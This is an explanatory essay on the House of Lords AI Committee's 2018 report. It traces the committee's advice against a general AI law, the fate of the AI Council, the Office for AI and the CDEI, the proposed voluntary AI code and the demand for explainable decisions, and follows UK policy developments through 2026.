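# The 2018 House of Lords AI Committee on Regulation, New Public Bodies, Explainability and Liability

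## The committee and its case against a general AI law

*AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018) is a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on how Britain should develop, use and govern AI. The House of Lords is the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. Its select committees are groups of members who take evidence on a subject and make recommendations. They cannot make law, and their recommendations do not bind the government, which by convention replies in writing.

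The Lords appointed this committee on 29 June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social effects of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee. Members received 223 written submissions, heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, visited the AI company DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network. They published their report on 16 April 2018. According to Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), the government replied on 28 June in Cm 9645, a command paper (a document that ministers lay before Parliament).

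The committee took four main positions on law and institutions. It advised against a general AI law for the time being, set tasks for three new public bodies, asked the Law Commission to examine legal liability, and held that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect a person's life unless the system can produce an explanation of its decisions. The first position shapes the others because, without a general law, existing regulators, new advisory bodies and the courts have to deal with the problems AI raises.

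### What the witnesses wanted

The committee asked whether the UK needed blanket AI-specific regulation, meaning one set of legal rules for all AI systems, whatever the sector or use. The 2018 report sorts the answers into three camps.

Many witnesses thought existing law was enough to regulate AI. techUK, a trade body for more than 950 companies, said the public's worries were about how AI systems use data. It considered data protection law already sufficient, with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) about to strengthen it. The Law Society of England and Wales, which represents solicitors, saw no obvious reason for more legislation and advised waiting until the technology was mature enough to tell whether the law had real gaps. Robert Fisher and six fellow academics pointed out that most AI is part of products already subject to regulation and liability. The Online Dating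 Association said lawmakers would struggle to keep up with the technology but could regulate its outputs, much as consumer law covers contracts, advertising and unfair behaviour.

Others wanted action at once. Sarah Morley and David Lawrence saw an urgent need for rules on AI and on the corporations that create and operate it. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate steps against injustice, because nobody could guarantee that algorithms would be free of bias. The law firm Bristows argued that regulation might speed up the adoption of AI, because robust rules make people trust risky things, and it cited aviation as an example.

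The middle camp preferred to regulate in stages. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, warned against governments writing rules in a hurry after something has gone wrong. It recommended principles first, with ethical frameworks to support industry self-regulation. Kemp Little, also a law firm, said that detailed legislation on technology can be nearly out of date on the day Parliament passes it. The grouping is loose, since the report also includes Joseph Reger, who told the committee that AI needs no regulation because countries are in a race.

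The committee noted that few witnesses gave it a clear sense of what specific regulation to consider. That probably hurt the case for immediate action more than any counter-argument did, because the committee could hardly recommend a law without knowing what it should contain.

### The arguments that persuaded the committee

The committee called several arguments against an AI-specific law persuasive and quoted three people who made them. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it both inappropriate and impossible to write one regime for all AIs. His objection is hard to answer when the rules are uniform and detailed, because a tumour detector and a film recommender may share a technique but almost nothing that a regulator would care about. It is much weaker against a statute that sets a few general duties and scales them to the risk, which is roughly what reformers ask for now. The committee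 rejected a blanket AI law, and hardly anyone had proposed another kind to it.

Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, argued that if the law regulates only "AI" software, some suppliers will stop calling their software AI. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by attaching duties to what a system does. Data protection law already works this way, since its rules on automated decisions apply whatever the vendor calls the product. But a firm can still try to avoid the rules on fully automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" at the end of the process. Fishenden was right that definitions invite avoidance, but this isn't a special objection to AI law, if he meant it as one.

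Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist, would have started from data protection law and asked what AI adds. That was sensible in late 2017, when the GDPR was months away and machine learning needed large amounts of personal data. The approach helps less when the harm does not come from how data is handled. The committee partly recognised this. In paragraph 368 of its report, it said that people must know where to take complaints about AI that go beyond data use, but it did not say who should receive them.

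The committee's case assumed that "AI" meant narrow systems, which perform specific tasks. It saw little to no progress towards general ones. A narrow tool is usually used in a particular sector, which may already have a regulator. A general-purpose model that one company sells to hospitals, banks and employers belongs to no sector when its maker builds it, and much of the argument in 2026 is about that stage.

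### Whether to create an AI regulator

A separate dispute concerned who should supervise AI. ORBIT, an observatory for responsible research in computing, agreed that the technology was too volatile for straightforward legislation. But unlike the Law Society, it concluded from this that Britain should set up an AI regulator to oversee the technology, help write standards and enforce them. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, also wanted an independent body to give algorithms legal and technical scrutiny.

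Javier Ruiz Diaz, policy director of the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, said a new regulator might overlap with many others, and preferred to make the existing ones competent in AI. Olivier Thereaux called a dedicated regulator premature. James Luke of IBM and two other witnesses thought AI was too much a part of ordinary business for a separate regulator to make sense.

The committee sided with the existing regulators and singled out the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, whose remit crosses sectors. The ICO was already stretched, and Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, compared its preparations for the new law to "changing a tyre on a moving car".

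### Paragraphs 386 and 387, and the reply

The conclusion itself is short: "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." The words "at this stage" tie the advice to 2018. Paragraph 386 then makes a rather modest claim for sector regulators, the public bodies that each supervise one field, such as medicines or finance. They are best placed, it says, to consider how any later regulation would affect their sectors. (The summary at the front of the 2018 report is bolder. There, existing regulators are best placed to regulate AI in their sectors, and must have adequate resources and powers to do it.)

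The committee attached two conditions to this advice. The Office for AI, a new civil service unit, should work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a new advisory body, to identify any gaps where existing regulation might not be adequate. Because the extra burden on regulators might be substantial, the committee also recommended seeking advice from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending on Parliament's behalf, to ensure that regulators, particularly the ICO, had adequate and sustainable resources (paragraph 387).

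The UK government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) accepts paragraph 386 outright. It promises a ministerial working group to look for areas where regulation needs to adapt, and a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which the committee had already welcomed. It answers paragraph 387 with the same £10 million, plus £9 million for the CDEI, but does not address the request about the National Audit Office. The money also doesn't resolve the committee's worry. The fund invited applications over 2018–2020 for new approaches to emerging technologies, and the CDEI's job was to advise, so neither would have helped if the ICO had too few people to investigate complaints.

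The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, objected in 2018 that the report would make the UK technology sector less competitive. This is an odd complaint about paragraph 386, because the committee recommended no AI-specific regulation. It had heard Bradley Love of the Alan Turing Institute warn that such regulation could make British industry lose its competitive advantage. The objection applies better to the committee's demand for explanations, which the committee admitted might delay some uses of deep neural networks.

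### A job applicant and the missing regulator

A graduate might apply for a job with a large retailer that scores applications with software and interviews the top tenth. If the graduate gets a two-line refusal, who can investigate it?

The ICO is the obvious candidate. The UK government told the committee that the Data Protection Act 2018 gives people the right to learn of automated processing and to challenge an automated decision. It also said that nobody should be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that significantly and adversely affects them, unless the law requires it. But the applicant has to suspect that software was involved, and if a recruiter approved the software's list in bulk, the retailer will say that a person decided. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, does not accept that a "human in the loop" is enough to make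 human involvement meaningful. It wants stronger and clearer rules, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

If the software marks down women or Black applicants, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could act under the Equality Act. But this kind of discrimination is hard to prove, because it shows up across hundreds of applications and each applicant sees only their own. The commission is also short of money. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) reports that the commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said was equivalent to a 35% cut.

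Now suppose the software merely selects candidates badly. It favours people whose hobbies resemble those of current staff, but does so evenly across the sexes and ethnic groups, and a recruiter glances at the list before sending the refusals. The ICO might still ask whether the retailer used the data fairly, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the hiring tool works. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a question to ministers in the Lords, Holmes names recruitment as a field with no competent regulator at all. He says rejected candidates do not know that AI was involved and would have nowhere to seek redress if they did.

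The search for gaps that the committee asked for in paragraph 386 should have found this one. It can arise without advanced technology, and paragraph 368 had almost described it.

### From the follow-up report to a promised law

Conservative governments kept to the committee's position against a general AI law for six years. In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's select committees, published a follow-up report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*. The committee wanted better co-ordination of AI policy and a move from deciding what the ethics are to instilling them in real systems, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). The law firm CMS, in *AI in the UK*, took the follow-up to mean that a separate AI regulation was not currently an option. In its *Government Response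 to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the UK government promised to take the warning about complacency seriously. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, called the government "non-committal" in the title of *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*.

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the white paper of March 2023, turned the committee's advice into a system. It set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress, and asked existing regulators to apply them, at first without a legal duty. Lord Harper, who sat in that government, still defends the approach and opposes a single AI regulator. But in a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, which Westminster Brief reproduces, he asked for a short Act that would oblige regulators to adopt the principles.

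Labour came to power in July 2024. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) quotes that month's King's Speech, which referred to legislation for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". In January 2025, ministers agreed with a Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and said a consultation would follow shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). This departed only narrowly from the 2018 position, because a law for the few companies at the frontier is not blanket regulation, and it targets the general-purpose systems that the Lords committee had largely set aside.

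No bill came, and by June 2026 the minister answering in the Lords was saying that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. She argued that AI has too many applications for one approach and that regulators understand the risks and the competition in their own markets. The government had written to 19 regulators in January to ask how each would enable safe innovation with AI. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in July the government again defended "context-specific regulation" and said it would legislate if it found gaps. This position is close to paragraph 386 of the committee's 2018 report.

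### Money, more than powers

On 4 February 2026 the EHRC, the ICO and Ofcom, the communications regulator, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights that bears directly on paragraph 387. According to Computer Weekly, they thought the law on AI-related discrimination was largely in place and that limited capacity was the constraint, so much enforcement happens only after harm has occurred. Stephenson's priority was for the government to fund existing regulators properly, including for joint work. The Lords committee had feared this shortage of capacity. Regulators have an interest in asking for money, but that does not change the fact that a budget was frozen for fourteen years.

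The three regulators conceded that none of them can refuse or approve an AI product before it reaches the market. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the committee, compared AI to pharmaceuticals and said no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Her comparison supports approval before release better than it supports a single AI regulator, because a medicines regulator covers only one sector. The witnesses preferred a body to co-ordinate the existing regulators. A small version already exists in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has linked four regulators since 2020.

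### Two committee members, eight years on

Lord Holmes of Richmond endorsed the 2018 report as a member of the committee, but he now wants what it advised against, or something close to it. Holmes (2026) calls the present approach piecemeal and says that having many regulators without AI expertise looks in practice like having no competent regulator. His private member's bill, a proposal from an individual member of Parliament, would create a statutory AI Authority to co-ordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor risks across the system. The 2018 report had already assigned the task of identifying gaps to the Office for AI, working with the CDEI, so Holmes's view of the problem has changed less than his view of legislation.

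Opening the June debate, he rejected the claim that it is too soon to legislate and the idea that one must choose between regulation and innovation. The minister accepted that regulation and growth are not a trade-off but still defended regulation by sector. A peer asked her what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She replied that consistency is not always the first principle and that each market's regulator is well placed to apply its own duties to the new technology. That is a fair answer for finance or energy, but it does not address the job applicant's case, because it assumes a regulator where there is none.

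Not every peer agreed with Holmes. Westminster Brief records one Conservative peer arguing in the same debate that red tape would favour large firms with compliance departments over start-ups. Baroness Harding wanted a commission of inquiry before any bill, modelled on the Warnock committee, which examined human embryology in the 1980s.

Clement-Jones seems to have changed his position too. Holmes records that the former chairman has introduced his own bill on automated decision-making by public authorities. In the June debate, a peer who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI policy, almost certainly Clement-Jones, went further. He cited Ada Lovelace Institute research in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and asked why the government would not bring forward a cross-sector framework. Because the committee had advised against a general law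 only "at this stage", both men can argue for one now without saying that the 2018 advice was wrong.

### The call for an AI bill and the government's order of priorities

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. It mainly objects to regulation at the point of use. It argues that large developers can pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems, although these deployers often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. Rijo sets out the remedy: obligations that rise with the risk, due diligence along the whole supply chain, prior approval for high-risk systems and outright bans on some uses. Codes of practice, which are quicker to update than an Act, would contain the detail. These proposals answer much of Reed's objection to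 a single regime and Kemp Little's about speed. They also include the specifics that the 2018 committee could not get from its witnesses.

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, has put international agreement first. In September he told the United Nations that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. On 30 November he gave senior MPs four principles to start from, reproduced in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026): human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and AI for good. Britain will pursue them through its 2027 G20 presidency, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that dedicated domestic legislation will have to wait for international agreement. There is a case for that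 order because the most powerful models come mostly from abroad, but it does not help people whom British employers reject using software already on sale.

The government's answer to the September report was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 1 December, when ten campaigners and academics wrote to Burnham to complain. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), demands an AI bill and an independent oversight body with real powers and resources. Big Brother Watch signed it, consistent with its 2017 evidence. Open Rights Group also signed, although it had told the Lords committee that a new regulator might only get in the way of other regulators.

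## The new public bodies and the voluntary AI code

The committee advised against a general AI law and gave the work of writing ethical guidance and watching for gaps to three public bodies that the government had already announced. The Hall-Pesenti Review, written for the government by the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the AI executive Jérôme Pesenti, proposed an AI Council in October 2017. The Council would bring in industry and outside experts to help co-ordinate the growth of AI in Britain. Ministers took up the idea in their Industrial Strategy that November and added a Government Office for AI to support the Council. They announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the same month.

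The committee was still taking evidence when these bodies were announced, and the announcements did not make clear who would sit on them or how they would work. The committee recommended what each body should do and how their roles should fit together.

### The AI Council and the Office for AI

Matt Hancock, the minister responsible for digital policy, told the committee that the AI Council needed members from small and medium-sized businesses, as well as users and developers of AI. Pesenti wanted the council to be fairly small and drawn from industry, academia and government, with one or two people from large companies. He expected the council to report every year on Britain's progress against agreed measures.

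The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wanted the AI Council to oversee a national policy framework for AI, find out what was speeding up or slowing down its use in business, and help set industry standards for intelligibility (how far people can understand an AI system). The Council would also lead industry in creating a voluntary way to tell consumers when AI is making a significant or sensitive decision about them. The committee urged industry to learn from AdChoices, a largely ineffective scheme for telling people about targeted advertising. In its June 2018 reply, the UK government promised to raise the matter with the Council. It said that, for now, each business would decide whether and how to inform its customers, which was more or less the situation the committee had wanted to change.

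The Office for AI was a joint unit of the business and digital departments, and its civil servants reported directly to ministers. The committee asked it to write the national framework, co-ordinate the other bodies and look for gaps in regulation. It also gave the Office smaller tasks, such as widening access to public datasets and running a bulletin board of public-sector problems that AI might help solve.

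### The CDEI and the comparison with the fertility regulator

Hancock described a very broad remit for the CDEI, which would develop an ethical framework, recommend policy changes, promote standards for the use of data, and argue publicly for the benefits of the technology. It would also develop data trusts (standard agreements for sharing data safely between organisations), another Hall-Pesenti idea. He told the committee he did not want to give the Centre so much to do at the start that "we are trying to boil the ocean".

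The committee nevertheless added to the list by asking the CDEI to make sure that people had a say in any data trust that held their data, to write guidance on sharing public data and on intelligibility, and to draw up a code of ethics for the whole economy.

Hancock's model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), created by a 1990 Act after the Warnock committee studied in vitro fertilisation. He admired how it brought ethicists and technical experts together to consider what should be done as well as what could be done. In her evidence, Baroness Harding had credited the Warnock committee with settling public opinion and so allowing Britain to benefit from the technology.

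But the HFEA is a regulator that licenses clinics, and Hancock insisted that the CDEI would not regulate anyone. In January 2018 the government advertised for a chair of an interim Centre, whose findings would inform the design of the permanent one. The government said it intended to put the Centre "on a statutory footing in due course", meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish it. The committee concluded from this plan and the comparison with the HFEA that the CDEI might turn out rather like a regulator. It warned ministers not to create one inadvertently, but added that the plans could serve as a blueprint if Britain ever needed an AI regulator.

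The CDEI's remit also created a tension between promoting AI and judging it. Hancock had seen this problem at the Alan Turing Institute, the new national centre for AI research. He kept ethics away from the institute partly because he wanted it to accept industrial sponsorship. The CDEI would not depend on sponsors, but it would still have to promote a technology it might need to criticise.

### The plan for co-ordination

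Nicola Perrin, who led a project on the use of patient data, had complained to the committee about a proliferation of proposed bodies. She asked it to make clear what was needed instead of suggesting yet another one. She said this before the government announced its three. The committee agreed with her, proposed no new body, and added an appendix to its report that assigned each relevant recommendation to an organisation. It also set out how the organisations should work together:

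1. The Office for AI would write the national policy framework, in step with the Industrial Strategy, and the AI Council would oversee it.
2. The Office would co-ordinate the Council, the CDEI, the Turing Institute and the GovTech Catalyst, a government team concerned with public-sector technology. The new AI bodies would agree their work programmes with one another every quarter, and the Office would consult the public.
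3. The government would make clear who around the Cabinet table was responsible for the framework.
4. Parliament would receive an annual report on progress, and officials would compare British policy with that of other countries.
5. The public would have a clear place to take complaints.

The committee blamed a lack of clear objectives for some of the benefits lost under earlier British AI policy. In written evidence, the academic Andrew Blick suggested a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee the government's use of AI, like the one that examines public spending. The Lords declined to recommend it, which made the annual report more important.

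The plan was sensible, but it relied heavily on the Cabinet minister because neither the Office for AI nor the Council could make a reluctant department co-operate. Quarterly meetings help organisations avoid accidentally duplicating each other's work, but they do much less to settle disagreements between departments. The Office would also act as the Council's secretariat, so the Council would be overseeing a framework written by its own support staff.

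The government answered all six recommendations on leadership and co-ordination in three paragraphs, almost entirely about the Turing Institute. It did not name a Cabinet minister or say where people should complain. For the annual report, it pointed to the Industrial Strategy's existing reporting arrangements and said they might need updating once the new bodies were running.

### The AI code

By late 2017 IBM, Sage, SAP and other companies had written their own ethical principles for AI. Kriti Sharma of Sage, which makes accounting software, had presented her company's principles to 1,500 developers in London, but she told the committee that such principles would not work if each firm acted alone. She wanted the government to help produce a common checklist. It was also unclear what a company's principles did in practice. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia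 how his company made sure staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer.

The committee also wanted a shared code because some public services were reluctant to share data when they did not know what was acceptable. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind access to 1.6 million patient records, and the Information Commissioner ruled that the deal did not comply with data protection law.

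Paragraph 420 therefore recommended a voluntary "AI code" for public and private organisations that develop or use AI. The committee suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. People should develop AI for the common good.
2. AI should be fair and intelligible.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that prepares them to flourish alongside AI.
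5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

The CDEI would draft the code with help from the AI Council and the Turing Institute, and some sectors would have their own versions. The drafters would add examples from practice and checklists for people who design or use AI. Organisations would have to show that they had considered setting up an ethics board.

Those additions would have provided most of the value, because the principles are hard to apply to a single company. An assessor could check whether a bank protects its customers' privacy, but the bank cannot guarantee every citizen an education, so that principle really applies to the government. The fifth principle matters a great deal to a weapons manufacturer but, apart from the word "deceive", hardly at all to a firm that sells payroll software.

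### Would a voluntary code have worked?

The technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch did not think voluntary measures were possible. He argued that there was no agreement or precedent on what was acceptable, so people would settle the open questions differently. He believed only law and regulation would be enough. The venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge thought good ethical governance made business sense, because companies that could show they had ethics boards and understood their own principles would attract customers and partners more easily than less transparent competitors.

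Burbidge's argument is plausible where the buyer bears the risk. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool has good reason to prefer a supplier with a good record. The argument is weaker for people applying to a retailer that uses hiring software, because the retailer, not the applicant, chooses the supplier. The retailer might even prefer a cheaper product with fewer checks.

Lynch was right that people can interpret a vague code to suit themselves, but his objection partly applies to legislation too. If nobody agrees on what is acceptable, Parliament will find it hard to define in law. The advantage of a law is that courts can settle disputed cases and create the precedents he found lacking.

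The committee went some way towards meeting his doubts. It wanted someone outside the signatory companies to check that they kept to the code, and suggested that the CDEI might do it. The Centre could advise organisations on how to improve and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. In time the code could also become the basis for statutory regulation. (This sits awkwardly with the committee's warning about creating a regulator by accident, since a body that inspects companies and withdraws its approval is already doing some of a regulator's work.)

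The government neither accepted nor rejected the code. It said the CDEI would choose its projects after a public consultation in the summer. It repeated the same two paragraphs a few pages later to answer the recommendations about the Centre in general.

### The Lords debate of November 2018

The House of Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. Lord Clement-Jones gave the government a "mixed scorecard", according to Parallel Parliament (2018), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He welcomed the appointment of a chair for the CDEI and its first two studies, on bias and microtargeting. But he regarded the government's recent AI Sector Deal, a package of almost £1 billion, as only a start towards a national policy framework. He asked when the AI Council, to be chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, would be operating, and whether the CDEI would have the resources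 it needed.

Lord Henley replied for the government, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018). He expected the CDEI to publish an operating strategy the following spring and to advise on gaps in regulation, but gave no date for the Council and did not answer the question about resources. He warned against repeating the mistake of early motoring law, which required a man with a red flag to walk in front of each car. That is an odd argument for light regulation, because Parliament later required drivers to have licences and insurance.

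Another peer, Lord Freyberg, asked whether a recently published code of conduct should be mandatory. Henley said it was voluntary and the government would consider how to enforce it. They were almost certainly discussing the health department's September 2018 code for data-driven technology, which was separate from the committee's proposed AI code.

### How the three bodies ended

The AI Council began work in 2019. According to the government's page *AI Council*, it focused mainly on public understanding of AI, skills and data-sharing. It advised ministers on the National AI Strategy of 2021 and the white paper of 2023. This was fairly close to the role the committee had in mind, although advising on a strategy is weaker than overseeing its delivery. Goldstaub was still chair and Hall still a member when the Council met two ministers on 21 June 2023 (minutes in AI Council, 2023). Sixteen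 days later the government announced that members' terms were ending. In the notice, *AI Council* (2023), it promised a wider group of expert advisers for the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), alongside a taskforce on the safety of the most advanced models.

The Office for AI ceased to exist on 6 February 2024. In a statement on Parallel Parliament (2024), ministers said that AI had become central to the work of DSIT and the rest of government, so the Office would no longer have a separate brand. Its staff joined a larger AI policy directorate. This may have been good for AI policy, since a directorate has more people than a small joint unit, but it removed the one organisation that the committee had made responsible for co-ordination.

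The CDEI lasted longest and produced the most. ITPro's *UK gov appoints first seats for Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* reports that its first board included the fertility expert Lord Winston and Sharma, who had asked the committee for a common checklist. The Centre completed large reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decisions, which its *Two year review* counts among its main achievements. It also worked on public-sector data-sharing and the use of data during the pandemic.

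The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation never gained the statutory footing the government had promised. In September 2023 ministers closed its advisory board without a public announcement, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that they seemed to have lost interest in an independent statutory body. The board's interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, said nobody had spoken to him before the decision, according to Computer Weekly (2023).

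The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit on the same day the Office for AI lost its name. The government's announcement, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, described it as a directorate supporting DSIT's mission and said the new name reflected its work more accurately. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) records that a minister later told Parliament the remit had not changed with the name. If both statements are right, the Centre had probably become a unit for encouraging adoption well before 2024.

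DSIT broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in January 2025. According to the unit's farewell blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), staff who worked on the public sector joined the Government Digital Service, while work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy) moved to a new AI Opportunities Unit. The team that studied public attitudes joined a group on digital inclusion.

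The committee feared that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would drift into being a regulator, but the real danger was its lack of a statutory basis. This let ministers close its board quietly and later divide its staff among other teams, which they could not have done so easily to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, a body set up by statute.

The AI code never appeared either. The nearest equivalent is the five principles in the 2023 white paper, listed in SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper* (2024). Like the committee's five principles, they cover fairness and helping people to understand AI, but they also include accountability and redress, which the committee had left out. The government addressed them to regulators, so companies had nothing to sign and no seal of approval to lose. Burbidge's prediction that customers would reward signatories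 was therefore never tested.

### A Cabinet committee on AI

In their follow-up report of December 2020, the Lords called for a Cabinet committee, a group of ministers with authority to settle policy across departments, to set the direction of the government's work on AI. This went further than their 2018 request for clear responsibility within the Cabinet.

When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and gave the Cabinet Office responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector adoption and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) also announces an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive overall strategy, which makes the taskforce the closest successor to the Office for AI. The Government Digital Service went to the culture department, so the CDEI's old work is probably now split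 between departments.

In *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, Wilson (2026) objected that Burnham had spread AI across four departments. The government argued that AI has to run through everything it does. The Lords committee would have recognised the worry about fragmentation, but it might also have welcomed the fact that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends Cabinet, as Wilson reports.

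On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair it, and its job is to pursue the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. As Prime Minister, he can overrule departments, which the Office for AI never could. But Cabinet committees meet in private, so this one will not by itself give Parliament the annual account of progress that the Lords asked for in 2018.

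## When an AI system must be able to explain its decisions

The proposed AI code would have required AI to be intelligible. In paragraphs 89 to 106 of its 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence set out how well people should be able to understand AI systems and what should happen to systems that fall short. Its position was stricter than its general advice on regulation would suggest, and would have kept some neural networks out of use for a time.

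### Why neural networks are hard to interpret

A bank can write a lending rule by hand, such as "refuse anyone who has missed three payments in a year". Anyone who reads the rule can see why the bank refused a particular customer. A neural network contains no such rule. It turns an application into numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. A training program, rather than a person, adjusts the weights, sometimes millions of them, until the network's outputs fit past examples.

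In a deep network, which has many layers, one missed payment can change thousands of intermediate numbers, and its effect on the result may depend on everything else in the application. Witnesses told the committee that even the developers of these "black box" systems cannot always be sure which factors led to a decision.

The chipmaker Nvidia was less worried, saying that machine-learning algorithms are often shorter and simpler than conventional software, and so in some respects easier to inspect. That is true of the code, but most of a network's behaviour comes from its weights. Timothy Lanfear of Nvidia made the better argument that people already rely on systems too complex to grasp as a whole, and that engineers can break these systems into pieces, test the pieces and act if something is wrong.

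### Technical transparency and explainability

Witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, so the committee used two defined terms. Technical transparency means experts can see how a system is put together, for example by reading its source code. Explainability means the system can present the information and logic behind a decision in a form people can understand.

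Source code alone does not show why a system made a particular decision. It does not include the input data for that decision or show how the system processed them, and the same code can behave very differently with different datasets. For example, two banks could train identical software on their own customers' data and then reject different applicants.

Chris Reed, a law professor, distinguished two kinds of transparency. A system has ex ante transparency if someone can explain how it makes decisions before anyone uses it. With ex post transparency, nobody knows the process in advance, but people can discover it by testing the system in the same circumstances. A bank, for example, could resubmit an application with one detail changed at a time and see how the score changes. Reed said any law requiring transparency must specify which kind. He would accept a lack of ex ante transparency where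 the benefits to society are large and compensation can make up for any loss, but not where fundamental rights are at risk.

The committee also recognised that different people need different explanations. The owner of a self-driving car may want to know why it chose a route, while an accident investigator needs far more detail about why it crashed. The statistician David Spiegelhalter warned against telling "everybody everything". He thought users needed information they could get hold of, understand to some extent and criticise.

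### What the committee demanded

The committee concluded in paragraph 99 that full technical transparency was difficult, perhaps impossible, for some AI systems and often unhelpful. But it considered transparency essential in certain safety-critical situations. It said regulators in those fields must be able to require more transparent systems, even if these are less powerful or less accurate.

In paragraph 105, the committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on an individual's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Where deep neural networks cannot yet do this, developers might have to delay particular uses until someone finds an alternative. Paragraph 106 asked the CDEI to write guidance with the Alan Turing Institute and standards bodies.

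It is hard for an explanation to be both full and satisfactory. A full account of one decision by a large network might list millions of multiplications, which would satisfy nobody. An account that a customer can use has to leave out nearly all of them. "Full" was an odd word for the committee to choose, since it had just quoted Spiegelhalter on this point. The committee also ignored Reed's advice by not saying whether an explanation found by testing the system from outside would count.

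### The objections

Some witnesses thought it unrealistic to hold AI to a higher standard than people, whose decisions can also seem illogical or impenetrable. They have a point, since a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent won't say so in the refusal letter. The ICO and the Turing Institute later put the question to citizens' juries. According to Wired-Gov's *When it comes to explaining AI decisions, context matters*, jurors expected an explanation from AI only where they would expect one from a person. But there is a good reason to hold a model to a higher standard, because a bank can run it on every application it receives, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants they deal with.

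Other witnesses worried about losing accuracy. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are easier to understand than deep neural networks and usually need less data, but the networks can be more accurate. How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. The ICO's *Task 3*, a chapter of later guidance on explaining AI, notes that interpretable models can perform very well when the data is carefully prepared, but that opaque ones are likely to be the most effective at classifying images or recognising speech. The committee's rule might therefore reduce accuracy only a little in lending but a great deal in radiology.

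Robert Fisher and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh described decisions made by deep learning as "completely unintelligible" and proposed judging systems by their results. They suggested licensing critical systems only if they pass a set of standardised tests, regardless of how they work inside. Their case is strongest in medicine, where the committee's readiness to give up accuracy looks most doubtful. If an opaque scanner misses fewer tumours than a transparent one, most patients have good reason to want the opaque one. In healthcare, the jurors also preferred knowing that a decision was accurate to knowing the reasons for it.

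Testing can also reveal discrimination that no single explanation would show, because testers can compare thousands of decisions. But it covers only the situations that testers think of, and good average results do not help someone whose case was decided wrongly. In recruitment and criminal justice, the jurors wanted explanations so that they could challenge decisions and check that they had been treated fairly. A rule that accepted strong test results in place of explanations for medical diagnosis, but not for hiring or sentencing, would have fitted this evidence better than paragraph 105 does.

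### Who would judge and enforce the rule

The committee did not say who would decide whether an explanation was satisfactory, and a developer, a customer and a regulator could easily disagree. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) was to write the guidance, but it had no power to stop anyone from deploying an AI system.

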